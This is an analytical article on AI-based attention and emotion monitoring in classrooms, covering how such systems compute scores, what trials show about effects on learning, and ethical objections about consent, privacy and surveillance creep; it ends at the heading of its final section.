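# Attention Monitoring and Emotion Recognition in Classrooms, and How Such Surveillance Spreads

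## What classroom monitoring systems measure and how they turn it into a score

Classroom attention monitoring uses cameras, brain-signal headbands and other sensors, along with software, to estimate how closely students are following a lesson and sometimes what they feel. Schools and developers want these estimates because inattentive students usually learn less, and one teacher cannot watch fifty students at once.

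Teachers already judge attention from students' gaze, posture and expression, a method that *Low-Cost EEG Multi-Subject Recording Platform for the Assessment of Students' Attention* describes as a subjective impression. In the late 2010s, companies began offering systems that score attention instead. The Beijing firm Hanwang launched its "Class Care System" in December 2017 and was soon testing it in seven Chinese schools, according to Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom*. University teams in Pakistan, Uganda, Vietnam and China have published prototypes since 2025.

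Attention is whatever a student's mind is on at a given moment. Engagement is a student's broader involvement in learning, which researchers usually divide into behaviour, feeling and thinking. No sensor records attention directly, so every system relies on a proxy, an observable sign such as a raised head that is used in its place.

### Identity, behaviour and inner state

Sales talk and news stories tend to run together three operations that can each work without the others.

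To take attendance, a monitoring system only has to identify who is in the picture. The system described in *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) turns each face into a list of 128 numbers and compares it with the lists for enrolled students. If the distance between two lists is below 0.6, the software marks the student present.

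Behaviour classification detects what a student is doing, such as reading, writing or lying on the desk. It can do this without identifying the student. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education* (2025) notes that low-resolution thermal sensors can tell sitting from standing without revealing who anyone is.

Inferring an inner state means going further and concluding that the student is bored, focused or happy. Emotion recognition software does this by assigning an emotion to a person based on signals such as the face, voice or body. Software that applies a label like "focused" also infers an inner state, even when it uses posture alone.

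Commercial products mix the three. Hanwang's software recognises each student and sorts behaviour into listening, answering questions, writing, interacting with other students and sleeping. An observer could check most of these, but "listening" is a guess about the mind of a student facing the blackboard. A rival system from the camera maker Hikvision, which one Hangzhou school used in 2018, classified six behaviours and seven facial expressions, including neutral and surprised.

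### From picture to label

A camera above the blackboard photographs the room at fixed intervals. Hanwang's camera takes one picture a second, or 2,400 in a 40-minute lesson. A Hanwang technician scornfully told Sixth Tone that Hikvision's took one every 30 seconds, or 80 in the same lesson.

Software then searches each picture for faces or bodies, draws a box around each one, and discards boxes whose confidence score is below a threshold the developers set. A tracking program links the boxes from one picture to the next so that each student's results are kept together. *SetEasy* (Xie, Yang and Liu, 2026) also links each box to a numbered seat.

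Some systems next locate landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, or estimate the angle of the head. *Autonomous AI Surveillance* (Hamza, But and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reports a student as asleep and sends an alert if, for example, the student's head tilts down for more than five seconds while the eyes stay closed over 70 percent of the time. Other developers skip the landmarks, as Ainebyona and colleagues do when they shrink the cropped face to 64 by 64 pixels and pass it straight to a classifier.

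The classifier is a neural network that gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, and the system usually keeps the most probable one. The network learns to assign these labels from examples that people have labelled. Developers also score a system's output against labels of this kind, called the ground truth, and they obtain these labels in very different ways.

*Real-Time Attention Monitoring System for Classroom* (2023), from the United Arab Emirates, started with 3,881 labelled pictures, some from its own classroom and some from web searches and photo sites. Its developers sorted nine activities into high and low attention. Only "focused", which meant facing the instructor or the projector, and "raising hand" counted as high. Reading and writing counted as low, along with eating and using a phone, so a student taking notes on the lecture would be classed as inattentive.

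In *Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition*, Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026) recruited psychologists and teachers in Hanoi to watch classroom video in five-minute stretches. The observers labelled a stretch "disengaged" if more than a quarter of the visible students seemed disengaged, and "active participation" if more than 60 percent seemed to be actively participating. Xie and colleagues had 23 teenagers rate five statements after every class, including "I paid attention in class" and one about only pretending to participate. In *EduGage* (2026), a video lesson stops so that the learner can rate their own engagement from 1 to 5.

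The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on where the labels came from. Nguyen and colleagues report 88 percent for classroom states, which means their software agreed with the observers 88 percent of the time. The figure reflects students' mental states only to the extent that the observers judged them correctly.

### From labels to a score

The last step is to calculate a score, which depends heavily on the weight given to each label. In the example below, a system photographs one pupil 80 times in a 40-minute lesson and gives each picture one of Hikvision's six behaviour labels. The counts and both sets of weights are invented. The score is the pupil's total points as a percentage of the 80 pictures.

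| Label | Pictures | Weight A | Points A | Weight B | Points B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Writing | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Raising a hand | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Standing up | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lying on the desk | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 80 | | 72 | | 44 |
| **Score** | | | **90** | | **55** |

Weights A give credit for everything except lying on the desk. Weights B score reading and writing as the Emirati developers did. Depending on the weights, the same 80 pictures of a pupil in one lesson can produce the score of a model student or of a problem student. The system records the pictures and measures the posture in each, with some error. People chose the interval between pictures, the list of labels and the weights, and they would also choose the score at which a parent receives a warning. Photographing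 the pupil every second would make the counts more precise, but people would still have to make all of those choices.

A labelling error carries into the total score unnoticed. In Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019), He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, gave the example of a student who puts his head in his desk to look for a pen. If three of the eight "lying on the desk" pictures showed a student doing this, correct labels would raise score A to almost 94.

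Real formulas involve more choices than the invented one. The Emirati system adds a point whenever a student is attentive and subtracts one otherwise, keeping the score between 0 and 100. If the score stops at those limits, the order of events affects the result, because a student who dozes when the score is already 0 loses no points.

Nguyen and colleagues score the whole room from facial expressions. For each time window, a minute for example, they take the share of faces showing each of seven emotions, adjust it for the classifier's confidence, multiply it by a weight for that emotion and add up the results:

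raw score = Σ (share of faces showing the emotion × weight of the emotion)

The weights range from 0.5 for a neutral face to 0.9 for fear, with happiness at 0.7. The system subtracts a penalty when the score fluctuates, then blends 70 percent of the previous value with 30 percent of the new one, and then gives later minutes more weight than earlier ones. The developers took their starting weights from educational psychology and tried 15,625 combinations to find those that best matched the observers' labels.

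The paper gives two contradictory rules for interpreting this score. One passage classes a room above 0.64 as active, while another classes a room at 0.64 or more as disengaged. The paper's reported averages, 0.742 for disengaged classes and 0.532 for attentive ones, fit the second rule, so a school that used the first would get reversed results. Even under the second rule, a room full of happy faces, each recognised with complete confidence, has a raw score of 0.7, which counts as disengaged unless the final rescaling lowers it. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the weights reflect "a specific pedagogical philosophy" and that a student working hard on a difficult problem may look angry or sad.

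### The headband

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. Hospitals have used it for decades. BrainCo, founded in the United States by a Chinese engineer, makes a classroom version with one electrode on the forehead and two behind the ears (Wang, Hong and Tai, 2019, *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms*).

Software splits the signal into frequency bands and measures the strength of each. *AttentivU*, a research system that responds to the wearer's engagement, uses theta (4–7 cycles a second), alpha (7–11) and beta (11–20) and combines them into an engagement index:

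E = β / (α + θ)

The index divides beta by the sum of alpha and theta because beta activity tends to rise during a mental task, while alpha and theta accompany lower alertness. With made-up strengths of 6 for beta, 8 for alpha and 4 for theta, the index is 6 / 12, or 0.5. If alpha then drops to 4, the index rises to 0.75 and the wearer is scored as more engaged.

*Multimodal art intervention for flourishing in lonely university students* uses another formula, an "attention index" that divides beta by theta, with somewhat different band limits. On the invented figures, this index stays at 1.5 because the formula does not include alpha. The study does not treat the index as a direct measure of attention.

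A ratio of 0.75 means little to a teacher, so the maker converts it to a simpler scale. BrainCo's Focus 1 headband, which teachers wore in the study *What can multimodal data tell us about online synchronous training*, gives a score from 0 to 100. The NeuroSky MindWave, a headset with a single sensor, also gives an attention score from 0 to 100, once a second. The company has not published the exact algorithm, according to *Controlling a Mouse Pointer with a Single-Channel EEG Sensor*, so nobody outside it can tell which steps are measurement and which are the company's own choices. The light on the front of BrainCo's headband is blue for relaxed, yellow for focused and red for very focused, as the South China Morning Post's *Can brainwave-monitoring headbands help students focus?* reported.

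Newer research adds sensors. *SAVVY* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines EEG with near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen in the outer brain. It uses both because head movement disturbs EEG and the near-infrared signal responds slowly. Its model then assigns a level of high, medium or low to people watching teaching videos.

### How cheap the equipment has become

In early 2019 Hanwang quoted 60,000 yuan (about $8,900) for a server that could handle five or six classrooms, 150,000 yuan for one that could handle twenty, and about 30,000 yuan to wire each room. Sixth Tone calculated that a school with 36 classrooms would need at least 1.38 million yuan, though the schools in the trial paid nothing.

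The recent prototypes run on hobbyist and consumer parts. Hamza and colleagues, at Gift University in Pakistan, capture video with an ESP32-CAM, a tiny camera board they chose partly for its price, and say its weak processor limits live analysis. Ainebyona and colleagues, at Soroti University in Uganda, use a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, and photograph the room every two seconds. The Hanoi system runs on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small low-power computer, and detects up to 50 faces at 25 frames a second. Its face detector takes up only 1.11 megabytes.

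Xie and colleagues made more use of equipment a school already has. Their software runs on the teacher's classroom computer with a consumer graphics card, but each student also wore a research wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. They state that the computer never writes raw data to disk, which seems inconsistent with their description of devices uploading data to a folder on that computer after every class.

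Training has become cheap too. Ainebyona and colleagues adapted a network already trained on general images, using 138 clips from a public collection of student videos and Google's hosted computing service. A small university department can now build what needed a specialist company and a government subsidy in 2018, although the costs are not directly comparable because a prototype's excludes installation, support and cabling for fifty rooms.

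### Who gets the number

These systems usually report to the teacher. The Ugandan dashboard shows who is present, a live bar chart of the four states it recognises (engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration), a trend line for the lecture and a history for each student. BrainCo's software sends the teacher alerts during the lesson and an analysis at the end.

Some systems also show results to the class. Hikvision's system put each student's score on a screen on the classroom wall and each class's attention level on a large display in the hallway, where the whole school could compare and rank the classes. The light on a headband is visible to anyone in the room. Hanwang's app showed parents what share of the week's lessons their child had spent "focusing". One report listed 94.08 percent, beside a grade average of 84.64.

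Administrators want aggregate data from classroom monitoring. EdSurge's *This Company Wants to Gather Student Brainwave Data to Measure Engagement* (2017) describes a 2017 BrainCo promotional video that told administrators they could find out when students concentrate best. Peking University's *University of Science and Technology of China's Smart Education Analysis System* reports that the University of Science and Technology of China has used its classroom video analysis to build an evaluation framework for teaching quality and educational management.

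A weekly percentage shown beside a class average already looks like a mark, and a school would need only a rule to count it as one. The same figures, averaged over a lesson, can be used to grade the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues advise schools against using their system to evaluate teachers, but the software would produce the same figures for a head teacher who ignored that advice. Xie and colleagues built a consequence into their program, which uses predicted engagement each week to recommend where every student should sit. The teacher then confirms or changes the plan.

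Critics use the term "surveillance creep" for the gradual extension of monitoring to purposes, people or consequences beyond those originally accepted. The technical design of these systems does little to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues list shops, assisted living and public-space safety among the other settings where their system would work.

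## The case for monitoring, and the evidence that it helps learning

Supporters of classroom monitoring include computer scientists who study emotion, university technology advisers, school managers and the companies that sell the equipment. Their combined argument is that teachers overlook many students who are lost or bored, that those students show it, that software can monitor every student at once, and that teachers who find out in time can adjust the lesson, so students should learn more.

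### The supporters' argument

*Breaking out of the Lab* (Hutt, Krasich and colleagues) cites estimates that students spend at least 20 to 30 percent of their time thinking about something other than the lesson, both in ordinary classrooms and when using tutoring programs. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) points out that self-paced software makes it even harder for one teacher to keep track of a class, because every student may be working on a different problem.

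The teachers who worked with Holstein and Aleven said that much of what they learn during a lesson comes from pupils' faces and body language. Researchers in affective computing, which builds software to detect and respond to emotion, want computers to read these cues. D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues (2008) described a version of the tutoring program AutoTutor that detected boredom, confusion, frustration and absorbed engagement from a student's conversation, posture and face. How accurately software can detect these states is disputed.

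Huamin Qu, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, helped build a system that charts students' facial expressions during a lecture. He told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that teachers could improve if they knew when students got bored or found a lecture too hard. *Use Case*, a briefing from Jisc, the agency that provides digital services to British universities, suggests alerting lecturers to struggling students in real time. ESG, a business school in Paris, planned to have software write a quiz on whatever an online student had missed. Managers at the Hangzhou school that installed Hikvision's cameras in 2018 told reporters that the data helped their teachers.

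A camera records quiet pupils as often as those who keep raising their hands, and unlike a quiz, it doesn't interrupt the lesson. Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, stress that their emotion detector runs without interrupting students' normal work. EdTech Magazine, which a technology reseller publishes, ran a 2026 article titled *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes*. Careful supporters, such as Pierre Dillenbourg in a chapter for the OECD, argue that classroom analytics helps teachers teach more effectively but that there should always be a teacher in the loop.

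Even if all of this is true, students may learn nothing extra. A teacher may know that a third of the room is bored without knowing why, or may respond in a way that does not help. Hutt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies of learning with technology, in which mind wandering and learning had a correlation of −0.24. Squaring that figure shows that mind wandering is associated with only about 6 percent of the variation in learning. Poor understanding may also cause some of the mind wandering, because students who cannot follow a lesson stop listening.

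Emotions are an even less direct guide to learning. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues argue in *I Feel Your Pain* that feelings affect learning only through their effect on thinking, and that confusion can be useful because students have to think hard to resolve it. They describe a program that deliberately confused students by having two animated characters contradict each other about a flawed experiment. A teacher who sees a "confusion" alert and immediately explains the answer might remove the confusion that was helping students learn. Only trials that measure learning can show whether the alerts help.

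### Tutoring programs that respond to mood and gaze

The simplest trials, which involve no teacher, compare a tutoring program that adapts as soon as it detects a student's state with a copy that does not adapt to that state.

In the AutoTutor trial that D'Mello and colleagues review, researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to use either the ordinary program or an "affective" version for two 30-minute sessions. When the affective version detected mild boredom, it conceded that the material could be dull and offered to help the learner through it, with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. Learners who knew little about the subject learned more with this version in the second session, but those who already knew a lot learned less with it in the first. The affective group also did better on a test of applying what they had learned to new problems.

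The trial had no group that heard sympathetic remarks at random moments, so the gain may have come from a friendlier tutor, whether or not the program read students' moods correctly.

UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutoring program that detects uncertainty in a student's voice, added an explanation when a student gave a correct answer but sounded unsure. Researchers randomly divided 72 learners among three versions: one that responded to uncertainty, one that never did, and one that added the same explanations at random. The responsive version did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its developers blamed errors in detecting uncertainty, which left the program with fewer chances to respond. *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) reports a later test of a tutor that also responded to disengagement. That tutor raised students' success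 at the task, but only among men.

GazeTutor, a biology tutoring program, used eye tracking to detect inattention. If it got no valid reading of a student's gaze for five seconds, it told the student to pay attention and repeated the material. In *Gaze tutor* (D'Mello, Olney and colleagues, 2012), 48 learners used the program with and without this feature, on different topics. With the feature on, they did better on questions that required deep reasoning, though they reported hardly any more engagement or motivation. Learners with high academic aptitude gained the most, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse.

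One program helped beginners, another helped the most able and a third helped men. Some of these differences may be real, but a researcher who divides a small sample into subgroups will often find a gain in one of them by chance. With five independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

Hutt and colleagues used $99 eye trackers in ordinary high-school biology classes. Their software used the last 30 seconds of a student's eye movements to estimate how likely it was that the student's mind had wandered. If the estimate was high, the tutor repeated the last point or asked a question about it, sometimes using the student's name. The detector was only moderately accurate, so the researchers chose prompts that would do little harm if they came at the wrong moment.

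Researchers randomly assigned 184 students to three groups: 107 received prompts based on their eye movements, 41 received prompts at random times, and 36 received none. All three groups sat in front of the same eye trackers, so students with randomly timed prompts had the same experience as those whose prompts were based on their eye movements. The sessions took place in a working school, where a random drug search with sniffer dogs interrupted one class.

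The groups did equally well on a test straight after the lesson. Three weeks later, the students filled in the gaps in a summary of each topic from memory. Those who had received real prompts remembered more, but only if they had known little at the start and had received exactly one prompt. Hutt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a reading program, in which students showed no immediate gain but better recall a week later.

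That repetition is encouraging, but the "exactly one prompt" group weakens the classroom result. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep them intact. Here the researchers sorted students after the lesson by how often the software had prompted them, and set aside 155 sessions with no prompts. Students whose minds wandered once may differ in many ways from students whose minds wandered constantly, and the researchers did not identify the equivalent students in the comparison groups. Students who received real prompts did report less mind wandering than those who received none, but they scored no higher on the immediate test.

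### Dashboards for teachers

Classroom cameras usually report to a teacher, so trials of teacher dashboards are a closer match. The best known tested Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses developed at Carnegie Mellon University. While pupils practise algebra on a tutoring program, the teacher looks around the room and sees a symbol above each pupil's head. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, "Zzz" appears after two minutes without work, and another symbol marks pupils who click through hints without thinking. The teacher can also open a screen showing a pupil's recent mistakes.

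Lumilo gets this information from the tutoring software, not from analysing faces, which makes it much easier to act on. A camera might label a pupil "confused", while Lumilo shows that the pupil keeps making the same error with a negative sign. Teachers often used the examples of actual mistakes to question the software's judgment. In one class, Lumilo flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher knew that this was out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling and learned that the pupil had just been through a break-up.

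The trial took place in 18 classes with eight teachers at four schools. Researchers divided each teacher's classes randomly among three conditions, so that a good teacher could not make one condition look better. Teachers wore no glasses in some classes, glasses that only let them see a pupil's screen from a distance in others, and the full version in the rest. Pupils took a test before and after two lessons with the algebra program. After excluding pupils who had missed a day, Holstein and Aleven had results for 286 of the 343 pupils.

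Pupils learned most when the teacher had the full version, and the extra gain came from those who had scored low on the first test, who caught up somewhat. In the other two conditions, pupils who started ahead pulled further ahead. Teachers with the full version spent much more of their time with the low scorers. According to the Hechinger Report, the researchers thought the alerts had drawn teachers to quiet pupils who needed help. In the pilot studies, a typical visit to a pupil had lasted about 24 seconds.

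This is the strongest evidence for the last step in the supporters' argument, but more than half of the gain also appeared when the teacher wore glasses without any analytics, according to The Hechinger Report. Pupils avoided work less when they saw the glasses, with or without analytics. The British education magazine Tes reported that the researchers wrote that this benefit "may be due to a motivational effect" of pupils knowing that a teacher was monitoring them. Holstein expected the effect to fade as the novelty wore off, and warned schools not to take the result as a reason to monitor pupils more. He did not want pupils to feel that the teacher was policing them.

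Two lessons are too short to test his prediction. A larger national study was due to start in April 2020, but schools closed for the pandemic. The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) has since granted almost $2 million for a new version, Lumilo 2, which about 60 middle-school maths classes will test by June 2027. According to IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), the researchers will randomly assign classes in two experiments. One compares live information with information that does not update during the lesson, and the other tests whether suggesting whom the teacher should visit helps. Because both comparison groups will still have a version of the tool, the experiments can show which features help, but not how much pupils learn compared with a class that has no dashboard.

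### The gains reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on emotion recognition report much larger gains, but their tests are much weaker. Gutiérrez and colleagues connected an emotion detector to Moodle, a widely used online learning platform, at a university in Quito. The detector used students' cameras, microphones and written work. It relied on federated learning, in which each student's phone or laptop trains the model and sends back only changes to the model, not the recordings. Students received encouraging messages, and teachers saw reports on the emotions in their class.

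The paper's headline figures are a 15 percent rise in participation and a 12 percent improvement in academic performance. They come from a comparison of one semester before the system arrived with one semester after:

| | Before | After | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation score | 67.5 | 77.6 | 10.1 | +15% |
| Average final course grade | 71.2 | 79.7 | 8.5 | +12% |

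The study had no control group, so anything else that changed between the semesters, such as the courses, exams or students, could have produced the difference. It also included no tests of statistical significance. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they have not established a cause, but they still describe a "measurable impact on student outcomes" in their conclusion.

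It is hard to believe that supportive messages and a dashboard alone raised grades this much. Grades had a standard deviation of 7.4 points before the system was introduced, so a rise of 8.5 points is about 1.15 standard deviations. If grades followed a bell curve, a student with the new average grade would have ranked above about 87 percent of the old class.

The study was not blinded, either. Students knew about the system because they had agreed to take part. Teachers saw the emotion reports, and some used the mid-term stress readings to adjust students' workload. A lighter workload can raise grades without improving learning. The participation score counted forum posts, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, and the system sent encouraging messages in those same forums.

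The paper also reports that students the system classed as motivated averaged 85 percent, against 65 percent for those it classed as frustrated. That comparison is partly circular. Gutiérrez and colleagues explain that the system checked its predictions against students' later participation and grades, and that they adjusted the model when the predictions did not match. A model adjusted this way will tend to class students with good grades as motivated.

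Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, report a 9.97 percent improvement in performance and three times as much interaction between students within 30 minutes. Their system also recognises emotions from images, sound and text, alerts the instructor and sends students recommendations. The abstract doesn't give the number of students or the length of the study, and it mentions no comparison group, so the precision of the 9.97 percent figure means very little. Neither paper's evidence is nearly as strong as that of the Lumilo trial or the classroom gaze trial, which had random assignment and comparison groups designed to separate the effect of the information from the effect of everything that came with it.

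### Whether teachers can use the reports

Richard Tong, then chief architect at the Chinese tutoring company Squirrel AI Learning, accepted that emotion recognition could be useful but doubted that classroom teachers could use it. Teachers "are overwhelmed already", he told IEEE Spectrum, and lack the time and training to read reports on individual students. He preferred to give the information to AI tutors that would adjust their own teaching, with the human teacher as a kind of head coach. The proposal suited his company, which sells computer tutoring. He said it would need much more capable AI than existed in 2020, and AI has advanced greatly since then.

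Holstein and Aleven partly agree with him. They note that developers often build teacher tools around whatever the technology can measure, and that teachers then struggle to act on the results. They answer that tools should show less, and show it at the right moment. Teachers wearing the Lumilo glasses saw a symbol, walked over and spoke to a pupil for a few seconds, rather than reading reports. One told The Hechinger Report that she could sometimes tell a pupil about a missing negative sign from across the room.

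That reply works for the kind of lesson in which researchers tested Lumilo. Software was teaching the pupils, so the teacher was free to move around. All eight teachers had taught maths for at least five years and had used tutoring software before. A lecturer explaining something to fifty people cannot stop for each alert, and would probably find it more useful to read a single figure for the whole room afterwards. IEEE Spectrum opened its article with an invented scene in which a professor checks his computer after a lecture and sees that most students lost interest when he went off on a tangent. No trial described here tested whether lecturers teach better after seeing such a figure.

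### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial of classroom emotion or attention monitoring would randomly assign each teacher's classes to have no cameras, cameras and a dashboard showing the pupils' real readings, or the same cameras and dashboard showing another class's readings. Teachers would agree in advance to the possibility of false readings, without knowing which of their classes had them.

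The comparison between real and false readings matters most. If classes with real readings learned more than classes with false ones, the information would be helping. If both did equally well and better than the classes without cameras, the benefit would come from pupils knowing that someone was watching, or from teachers paying more attention. A school could get that benefit without software that is supposed to recognise boredom.

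The trial would need to last a full school year, so that any novelty wore off. Examiners who did not know which class a pupil belonged to would set and mark the tests, including one several months later. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance, including any subgroups they meant to examine, and compare the groups as originally assigned. Weaker and stronger pupils would be obvious subgroups, since AutoTutor and GazeTutor had opposite effects on them.

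It would also have to be much bigger than anything so far. Suppose that monitoring raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a modest but worthwhile gain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 percent threshold, a trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 392 pupils in each condition:

pupils per condition ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

Pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar results, so each extra pupil from a class adds less information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. For classes of 25 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4. The trial would need about 1,330 pupils, or 54 classes, in each condition, for a total of 162 classes. A test at the start of the year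 could reduce that number considerably, because researchers could adjust for what pupils already knew. The Lumilo trial had 18 classes, and the Quito study did not randomly assign any.

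## Objections that would hold even for an accurate system, and the middle position

Even if a large trial showed that monitoring raised test scores, some critics would want it kept out of classrooms. In *Facial recognition technology in schools*, the media and education scholars Andrejevic and Selwyn quote the AI researcher Kate Crawford's remark that such tools are "dangerous when they fail and harmful when they work". McStay, in *Automated empathy in education*, shares the common doubts about the science of emotion recognition but denies that they are the core problem. If critics complain only that the software guesses badly, developers can respond by collecting more data about the student's body, history and surroundings.

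### Refusing a school that grades you

One argument is that an institution should record intimate facts about people only if they freely agree, and that people cannot freely agree when the institution can punish them for refusing. Schools have that power, so a signed consent form does not justify monitoring, even if the software is accurate.

In a report on China's emotion recognition market by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2021), Hu Ling, a law professor in Shanghai, said that schools "hold the power to evaluate, punish, and expel", so parents will not risk a child's future by standing up to them. The Swedish data protection authority reasoned similarly when it fined a school for taking attendance by face recognition. On the online learning platform described in *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (2026), learners consent to monitoring when they enrol and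 must accept a form and a proctoring declaration before the first video plays, so they can refuse only by not taking the course.

Applied strictly, however, this argument would also rule out exams, homework and roll calls, which students cannot refuse either. Schools justify those by saying that teaching needs them. Without free consent, then, a school has to show that monitoring is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. No school could show that with the current evidence about learning, but a strong trial result would make it easier.

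In *Teaching without emotions*, the Polish legal scholar Kupiec makes a version of this objection that does not depend on consent. He argues that institutions should not base decisions on students' inner states, and he interprets the European Union's ban on inferring emotions in education as an application of that principle. Some commentators think the ban is based on the weakness of the science and would lose its justification once the software improved. Kupiec replies that its main basis is the imbalance of power, which would remain even if the system were perfectly accurate. A student can reread an exam script and dispute the mark, but has no similar evidence for disputing a record that gives a 70 percent probability of boredom at 10.14.

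Kupiec's version of the objection would still hold after a successful trial, but it applies only to readings that can affect a student's standing. He accepts that a role-play exercise for actors or teachers falls outside the ban if nobody uses the results to make decisions about the participants.

### Feelings and wandering thoughts

People need to keep some feelings and thoughts to themselves, and software that infers them reveals them to others without consent. If that is wrong, a more accurate system is worse because it reveals more. McStay argues that people need "mental and emotional reserve" to flourish. He cites General Comment No. 25, the United Nations guidance on children's rights in the digital environment, which treats emotion analytics as an interference with children's privacy and freedom of thought. ARTICLE 19 says that freedom of expression includes the right not to express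 oneself. Andrejevic and Selwyn defend blending into the background as a legitimate way for students to cope with school.

Supporters can reply that pupils' faces are already on view in a classroom and that teachers have good reason to want to know who is following. This is a good defence of counting raised heads, but a weak one of using headbands, which pick up a signal nobody in the room could see, or of detecting feelings that have nothing to do with the lesson. The teacher who learned of a pupil's break-up while using the Lumilo glasses had asked how the pupil was, and the pupil could have kept quiet. Software that correctly detected grief would have taken away that choice.

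Some evidence suggests that students care more about control than about accuracy. In an experiment reported in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 132 students at Australian universities watched videos of mock-up systems that tracked gaze or read facial emotion. They then compared six concerns in pairs, choosing the more worrying of each pair. Students picked lack of choice about the technology in more than three-quarters of its comparisons, lack of control over private information in about 70 percent, and inaccuracy in fewer than 40 percent.

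The wording probably biased this result. The comparisons described inaccuracy as failing to notice when a student needs help, which is less alarming than mistaking what a student feels. In written comments, more students raised misreadings (58) than privacy and data misuse (44), although the most common complaint was discomfort at constant observation (78).

### Room to be bored, puzzled or wrong

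Learners spend part of their time lost, bored or mistaken. If they know they are being scored, they will try to look good, and may avoid the confusion they need to work through. The Chinese blogger Ye Kefei, whose article appears in China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), warns that counting raised heads penalises students for being confused or pausing to think. In *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, He Tao (何涛, 2026) defends adult students who stop paying attention during a part of the lecture they already know.

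Chinese academics quoted by ARTICLE 19 fear that pupils will develop "performative personalities" and feign interest. A philosophy lecturer interviewed in China Newsweek's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) worried that, in the long term, students under too much supervision may feel that they need not study when nobody is checking.

Much of this objection applies only to crude measures. A student can fool a head counter by looking up, but not a perfect attention detector, and a system that recognised useful confusion would not have to mark it down. The pressure would remain, though, and might grow, because students could score well on a perfect detector only by concentrating all day, and every student's mind wanders at times. Exams also put students under pressure, but they come on known days and leave ordinary lessons free for mistakes. This argument depends on facts more than the privacy argument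 does, because experiments could test whether monitored students ask fewer questions or choose easier problems.

### What a score does to teaching

Pupils are more willing to admit confusion to a teacher they trust, and teachers learn to read pupils by practising. Constant scoring gives pupils a reason to hide confusion and teachers a reason to stop looking for it. Andrejevic and Selwyn call this loss of practice "social de-skilling". They also expect one automated step to lead to another, because a school that collects more data than its staff can read will want software to analyse it, and then software to act on it.

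Labels can also damage the relationship between teacher and pupil. According to ARTICLE 19, the Chinese company Taigusys Computing sold schools a system that combined behaviour readings with grades to sort pupils into types. A pupil who listened attentively but got bad marks was the "falsely earnest type". Correct readings would not help this pupil, because the category itself is insulting. A teacher who saw the label might treat a hard-working child as a fraud.

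Andrejevic and Selwyn warn that such systems could de-skill teachers, but they offer no measurements. The Lumilo trial is a counterexample, since its alerts drew teachers towards their pupils, though teachers could check those alerts against pupils' actual mistakes. A school could look for de-skilling by switching the system off after a year and testing whether teachers had become worse at spotting which pupils were lost.

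### How a machine differs from a watching teacher

Supporters answer all four arguments by noting that teachers have always watched faces, guessed moods and given marks for participation, usually without asking permission. Chinese universities also sent people to count raised heads before they bought cameras to do it. A lecturer in Henan told China Newsweek that inspectors visit every class and that his faculty posts low counts in a group chat, which embarrasses the teacher.

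Opponents answer that a machine changes the scale. A teacher who spent 40 minutes looking only at fifty students in turn would have 48 seconds for each. Hanwang's camera captures each of them 2,400 times in that period. Students can also see where a teacher is looking, but cannot tell what software infers about them.

The system's results also last longer and reach more people than a teacher's observations. A database can keep a record of a yawn for years after a teacher would have forgotten it. Hanwang's app sent reports to parents, and one student at a Beijing school that used the company's cameras worried that universities might see his lapses in attention. Once attention is recorded as a number, a school can add it to a grade without any teacher having to decide that the student deserves that grade.

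This answer is weaker than it looks, because schools decide how long data lasts, who sees it and whether it counts towards marks. A teacher can also keep written records, share them and use them for grading, and a school could delete its camera data every evening. A teacher's participation mark may even be less fair than an automated count, since it depends on whom the teacher notices and likes. Only the scale of the monitoring comes from the technology, and that scale also allows software to identify quiet pupils.

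Opponents therefore need a further claim, such as that constant observation is wrong in itself or that schools will not keep to their own limits. The Hangzhou school that installed Hikvision's cameras offers some support for the second claim. ARTICLE 19 reports that the school introduced face recognition in 2017 for cafeteria payments, then used it to track library loans and to send parents annual reports on what each pupil had eaten.

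### The middle position

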